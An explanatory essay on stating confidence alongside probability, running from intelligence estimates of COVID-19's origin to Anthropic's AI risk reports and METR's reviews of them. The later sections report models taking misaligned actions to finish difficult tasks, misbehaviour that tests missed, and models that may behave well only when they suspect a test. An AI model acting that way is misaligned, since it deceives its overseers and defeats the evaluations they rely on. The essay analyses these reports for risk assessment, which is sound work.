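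Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A 90 percent estimate scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower is better. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25. Spending two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274.

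These were quick survey answers, and finished intelligence may be better. Friedman cites a study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident.

Overconfidence in this sense means giving probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100 percent. It is separate from analytic confidence, so an official could be overconfident while correctly reporting that the evidence was thin. There is no agreed way to score statements of analytic confidence. If the Ruritanian navy does commission its submarine, that slightly supports "probably" but does not show whether "moderate confidence" was the right label.

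Hit rates are not an adequate substitute, because a doctor who rules out a rare disease without a test is nearly always right. Responsiveness comes closest to something that can be checked, because an agency could record how much its analysts expected their estimates to change and compare that with how much the estimates actually changed.

### "Low confidence" and the origin of COVID-19

The best-known recent confidence levels concern the virus that causes COVID-19. According to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins*, published in August 2021, all the agencies found two explanations plausible, natural exposure to an infected animal and a laboratory incident, but they disagreed about which was more likely:

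- **Natural exposure most likely:** four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, with low confidence.
- **Laboratory incident most likely:** one agency, with moderate confidence.
- **No agreed view:** analysts at three agencies.

Readers cannot settle the matter by counting judgments or by letting one "moderate" outweigh five "lows", because confidence levels are not votes or weights and agencies may use different criteria for them. The summary gives the inherent risk of work on coronaviruses as the reason for the "moderate" judgment. That is a general assumption more than evidence about this outbreak, so it would justify little confidence on Friedman and Zeckhauser's first dimension. The agency may have had better grounds that the public summary left out.

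The summary also states that most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered". That sentence combines a confidence level with a likelihood, which the directive had prohibited six years earlier.

A fuller ODNI report followed that October. The extract in the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency's 'case' for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis* shows that some analysts at the undecided agencies also favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. "Undecided" therefore covered a range of opinion as well as doubt. By 2023, "almost all" agencies judged that the virus was not engineered, but a later ODNI report gave no confidence level for this judgment, as the campaign group U.S. Right to Know complained in *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin*. More agencies had reached the conclusion,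 but readers could not tell whether any of them had better grounds for it.

For years the CIA declined to say whether COVID-19 had a natural or a research-related origin. Its director William Burns asked for a clear determination in the last weeks of the Biden administration, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. In January 2025, under his successor John Ratcliffe, the agency judged "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely" than a natural one, but said both remained plausible. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* includes the full statement and reports that the change came from fresh analysis, not new intelligence.

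A reader can infer from this that the CIA thought a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but that it considered the basis for this judgment weak. The reader can't tell how likely, because "more likely" could mean 51 percent or 80 percent. The separate scales are supposed to keep readers from taking "low confidence" as a sign that the figure was near 51.

Readers also can't tell from the one-word label what was weak. CBS News said it suggested that the evidence was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory", which are three different conditions. The 2021 summary is more informative because it gives reasons. Agencies lacked clinical samples and a full picture of the earliest cases, so the evidence was poor. They weighed the same reporting differently, so the range of opinion was wide. Information about the first patients might change their view, but getting it would probably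 require cooperation that China was withholding. More work was therefore unlikely to change the estimate much, so on the third dimension the judgment deserved fairly high confidence.

Some readers leave out the confidence level entirely. Fact-checkers at Science Feedback criticised a Daily Mail headline that the CIA "now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". The headline also left out the comparison with a natural origin. Better definitions would not have prevented either omission.

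The dispute has since turned to how the agencies reached their judgments. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released documents that she said show Anthony Fauci, formerly the top US infectious disease official, influenced the assessments (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). If she is right, some of the agreement among analysts was less independent than it looked, which readers can't tell from a confidence level either.

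### Repair the labels or replace them

The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 relies on sources up to April 2019, before any of these judgments, but its complaints fit them well. The paper describes inconsistent criteria and "what appears to be a default to 'moderate'" in most products, though it gives no count. If that is right, readers learn little from the label, because they would have guessed it anyway. The paper also reports critics' charge that confidence levels make judgments seem more precise than they are and borrow a tool that belongs in statistics.

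They set out four options. One is for the agencies to reinforce confidence levels by keeping the idea and writing one clear set of criteria for everyone. They recommend testing any such guidance before it becomes final, in a trial it could fail, because earlier revisions had led only to more revisions. This option assumes that the idea is sound, and they suspect it is not.

The second option is to refine the levels by taking the concept apart and rebuilding it, for instance because it misses an important aspect of certainty or can't register significant changes. The third is to replace the levels with another way of measuring and conveying uncertainty. The last is to do nothing. The paper does not choose among the options, but asks readers to vote in a survey and calls for more study of whether confidence levels are useful at all.

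Friedman and Zeckhauser's remedy, to report the three dimensions separately, falls between refining and replacing. It keeps the idea that a probability needs a companion but gives up the single scale. Applied to the CIA's judgment, it might read:

> A research-related origin is likely. We have little direct evidence about the first infections. Analysts who have seen the same reporting disagree substantially. We do not expect further work to change this estimate much unless China releases data on the earliest cases.

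The wording is invented, and so is "likely", because the CIA did not publish a probability. But a reader of this version would know what was weak and whether to wait for more information.

The remedy also answers part of the university paper's strongest objection, that the same factors determine both the probability and the confidence in it. The objection is fair for evidence, which affects both, but it doesn't apply to responsiveness, because whether China will release its data has no direct bearing on where the virus came from.

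Separate reporting has its own risks. Analysts could default to "moderate" on three ratings as easily as on one, and three would take longer to read. Sentences like those above are harder to write by default, because each has to state something about the case. Analysts could write them under the present rules, which leave confidence levels optional. Friedman and Zeckhauser's first experiment gives some reason to expect that officials would use them. The experiment did not compare the sentences with the label they would replace, but a follow-up could easily do so by giving half the respondents the same three scenarios with "low confidence" in place of the sentences.

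## Should AI risk assessments state confidence separately?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concluded that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this conclusion in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methodology would detect a higher risk.

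METR does not follow ICD 203. If it did, the conclusion might read:

> There was almost no chance that misalignment in the models Anthropic had by July 2026 would lead to catastrophic harm. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. The models' limited capabilities support it, but the methods used might have missed a higher risk. We have low confidence in any claim that the models were free of misalignment, because the evidence falls far short of ruling it out.

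This is only an illustration, since METR gave neither a probability term nor a confidence level. "Almost no chance" may also be a poor translation of "low", because it covers 1 to 5 percent in ICD 203, while someone who calls the risk of a catastrophe low may mean far less than 1 percent. The directive has no terms for probabilities below 1 percent. Analysts who write about elections and submarines seldom need them, but AI risk assessors would have to add terms or use numbers.

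The rewrite does show that METR was judging both whether the models would cause a catastrophe and whether they were misaligned. Its judgment about catastrophe depended mostly on what the models could not yet do. A more capable model could therefore undermine that judgment even if the evidence about alignment stayed the same, and the word "low" doesn't convey this.

METR's agreement also adds less support than a second opinion usually would. Jurkovic and colleagues based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so both organisations were judging the same evidence. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

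A writer can convey both a probability and their confidence in it without a formal scale. For example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

### What the confidence rests on

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its capabilities.

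That is more useful than "moderate confidence" would have been, because readers can judge the support for themselves. Weeks of public use are good evidence against faults that appear often and visibly, but much weaker evidence against rare ones. If a model has no disasters in 1,000 independent and equally risky occasions, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the disaster rate is still about 3 in 1,000. And a model that behaves badly only in situations that the public rarely creates could show no problems in those weeks.

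METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March was about the tests of the model's alignment. METR thought that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, might have weakened the results. It had also seen some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there could be more. METR did have evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete (METR, 2026).

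In February, Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) said it did not think that the report "adequately supports its conclusion". This does not imply that METR thought the risk was high, since a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is poor.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had also seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, according to a news item on the brokerage site Webull. Yet Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It therefore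 seems to have raised the rating at least partly because it was less sure that the risk was very low, though the incidents were also direct evidence that the models could misbehave.

In the same report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low and said it was less confident in that assessment than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", according to Webull. A saturated test no longer registers improvements. Anthropic therefore stated its doubts about R&D separately from the rating, while its doubts about misalignment seem to have partly influenced the rating itself.

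The R&D rating may have changed along with the confidence in it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal website ai.rud.is, describes the rating as unchanged at "low", but METR's May review describes the February report as arguing for "very low". If METR's description matches the formal rating, Anthropic both raised the rating and reported less confidence in it.

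Either practice can be reasonable, because doubt about a safety argument is sometimes a reason to raise the probability of harm. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Suppose that a safety argument gives a risk of *p*, that there is a chance *q* that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is *r* if it is. The total risk is then:

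(1 − *q*)*p* + *qr*

If *p* is 0.1 percent, *q* is 10 percent and *r* is 5 percent, the first part is 0.09 percent and the second is 0.5 percent. The total is 0.59 percent, almost six times the argument's estimate. Most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Reducing *p* to zero would still leave a risk of 0.5 percent, while halving *q* would bring the total down to about 0.35 percent.

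The formula also shows what a single rating leaves out. The figures in this table are invented:

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *r* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Incidents cast doubt on the safety argument | 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 0.59% |
| The argument is as sound as before, but gives a higher risk | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 0.59% |

A company that called anything below 0.5 percent "very low" would raise its rating to "low" in both the second and third rows, but it should respond differently to each. In the second row, most of the risk comes from possible flaws, so the company should check its argument and improve its tests. In the third, checking would help much less, and the company needs better safeguards or a safer model.

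Doubt raises the total probability if *r* is higher than *p* and reduces it if *r* is lower. If the two are equal, a flaw makes no difference. For catastrophes, *r* will usually be higher, because an estimate of 0.1 percent can be too high by at most 0.1 percentage points but too low by almost 100. An estimate near 50 percent can be wrong by about as much in either direction.

*r* is the hardest number to supply because the assessor has to estimate it without relying on the argument. For an aircraft part, the assessor could look at how often similar parts have failed, but there is no comparable record for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. With *p* and *q* as in the first calculation, the total is 0.19 percent if *r* is 1 percent and 2.09 percent if *r* is 20 percent. An assessor who gives only one total hides this elevenfold difference, which depends on a guess about *r*.

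### Strength of knowledge and confidence in a safety case

Risk scientists have long reported something like analytic confidence under the name "strength of knowledge". Roger Flage and Terje Aven (2009) proposed criteria for it in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*. Knowledge is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are lacking, experts disagree, or the phenomenon is too poorly understood to model. It is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and good models exist. The assessor reports the strength of knowledge beside the probability.

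Anthropic's judgment about R&D fits this approach well. The rating is "low", and the knowledge behind it has become weaker because the tests no longer measure what they used to. The criteria would also require an assessor to specify the kind of weakness, which the phrase "less confident" leaves out.

But this approach can leave readers unsure whether the probability already allows for the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose an assessor reports "a risk of 0.1 percent, based on weak knowledge". If that figure comes straight from the argument, readers have to correct for possible flaws themselves, and many will just remember the number. If the assessor has already corrected it, a cautious reader may correct it again and end up with too high a figure. The assessor can prevent both mistakes by stating whether the probability includes the correction.

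Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often use "confidence" differently, to mean the probability that the argument's top claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to estimate this probability for an argument that an AI model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found confidence hard to quantify, although the attempt could expose weak points and so improve the case.

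This kind of confidence determines *q* directly. If the top claim is "the risk is at most 0.1 percent" and confidence in it is 90 percent, then *q* is 10 percent. The total risk also depends on *r*, which the claim doesn't cover. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) make the worst-case assumption that failure is certain whenever the claim is false. The total risk is then at most 10.09 percent. This bound is safe but loose. To show that the risk of catastrophe is below 0.2 percent, a developer would need about 99.9 percent confidence in the claim.

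Such confidence is hard to reach in a long argument. If a top claim depends on four others, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 81 percent if they are independent. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent.

Several separate arguments for the same claim have the opposite effect, since each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this structure in places. One of its main claims is that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and it gives four lines of support. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company actually trained the models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

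Four moderately strong lines of evidence can together make a strong case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor starts from even odds, that either of the first two lines alone would lower the probability of misalignment to 30 percent, and that either of the others alone would lower it to 40 percent. If all four are independent, together they lower it to about 7.5 percent. But if one hidden fault could defeat all of them, the result may be little better than the 30 percent from the best single line. One such fault might be that the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that the model may be more aware of being evaluated than Anthropic believes. A confidence statement for "very unlikely" should therefore include how far the four lines depend on each other, which likelihood words for the separate lines can't convey.

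The two senses of "confidence" also cause the confusion that ICD 203 tries to prevent. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from its summer 2025 models. It also expressed moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, dangerous goals of its own. A safety engineer could read "moderate confidence" as a probability of perhaps 70 or 80 percent, while an intelligence analyst would read it as a description of the evidence.

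### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has more detailed rules than either field. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues wrote them in a 2010 guidance note for the lead authors of the panel's fifth report. Lead authors first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then judge the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both judgments to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against interpreting a confidence level as a probability.

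A separate scale covers likelihood. "Likely" means 66 to 100 percent, "very likely" 90 to 100 percent and "virtually certain" 99 to 100 percent, so each term's range includes those of the stronger terms. "Exceptionally unlikely" means 0 to 1 percent. It would describe a 0.59 percent risk of catastrophe better than any term in ICD 203, though it would also cover a risk a thousand times smaller.

The panel's rules have two advantages over ICD 203. They give everyone the same definitions of the confidence levels, and they let readers see whether confidence is low because there is little evidence or because experts disagree. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, the rules cover the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion but leave out responsiveness to new information, which an AI developer deciding whether to delay a release would particularly want to know.

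Assessors of AI risk would also have to be careful with "agreement". The IPCC draws on many research groups that use different models and data. When Anthropic and METR both say "low" after reading the same internal report, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among those groups.

The IPCC and ICD 203 also differ on whether to state a likelihood when confidence is low, and this difference matters more for catastrophes. The IPCC normally reserves likelihood terms for findings in which it has high or very high confidence. For less certain findings, it often gives only a confidence level. This protects readers from false precision about, for example, rainfall in a particular region. If AI risk assessors did the same, they might give no probability for the outcomes that worry people most, even though weak evidence may be a reason to put the probability higher. ICD 203 is better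 here because it allows analysts to state a likelihood and say that the basis for it is poor.

International reports on AI could adopt either ICD 203's general guidance or the IPCC's grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes gaps in the evidence in ordinary prose, which is closer to ICD 203's approach. There appears to be no published proposal to apply ICD 203 itself to AI risk assessments.

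### When readers cannot see the evidence

Some researchers would focus on publishing evidence instead. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks that companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls for companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators are competent. Cotra also argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become much more powerful.

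A confidence level would not satisfy her. It is one more judgment readers must take on trust, and a company could choose "moderate" as easily as it now chooses "low". If all the evidence were public, expert readers would hardly need the label.

But much of the evidence is not public, and some will stay secret for commercial reasons. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company's data and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

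Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. People could reasonably disagree even though METR already had access to the material. In the October review of misalignment, METR had only Anthropic's report to go on, so more access might have changed the estimate. The label "moderate confidence" could fit both conclusions, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the weakness was limited access or ambiguous evidence.

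METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although the company had said they had not. Readers would not have learned of that dispute from a statement of confidence in the word "low". The assessors would have to give a separate probability that the models had crossed the threshold and explain how good the evidence for that probability was.
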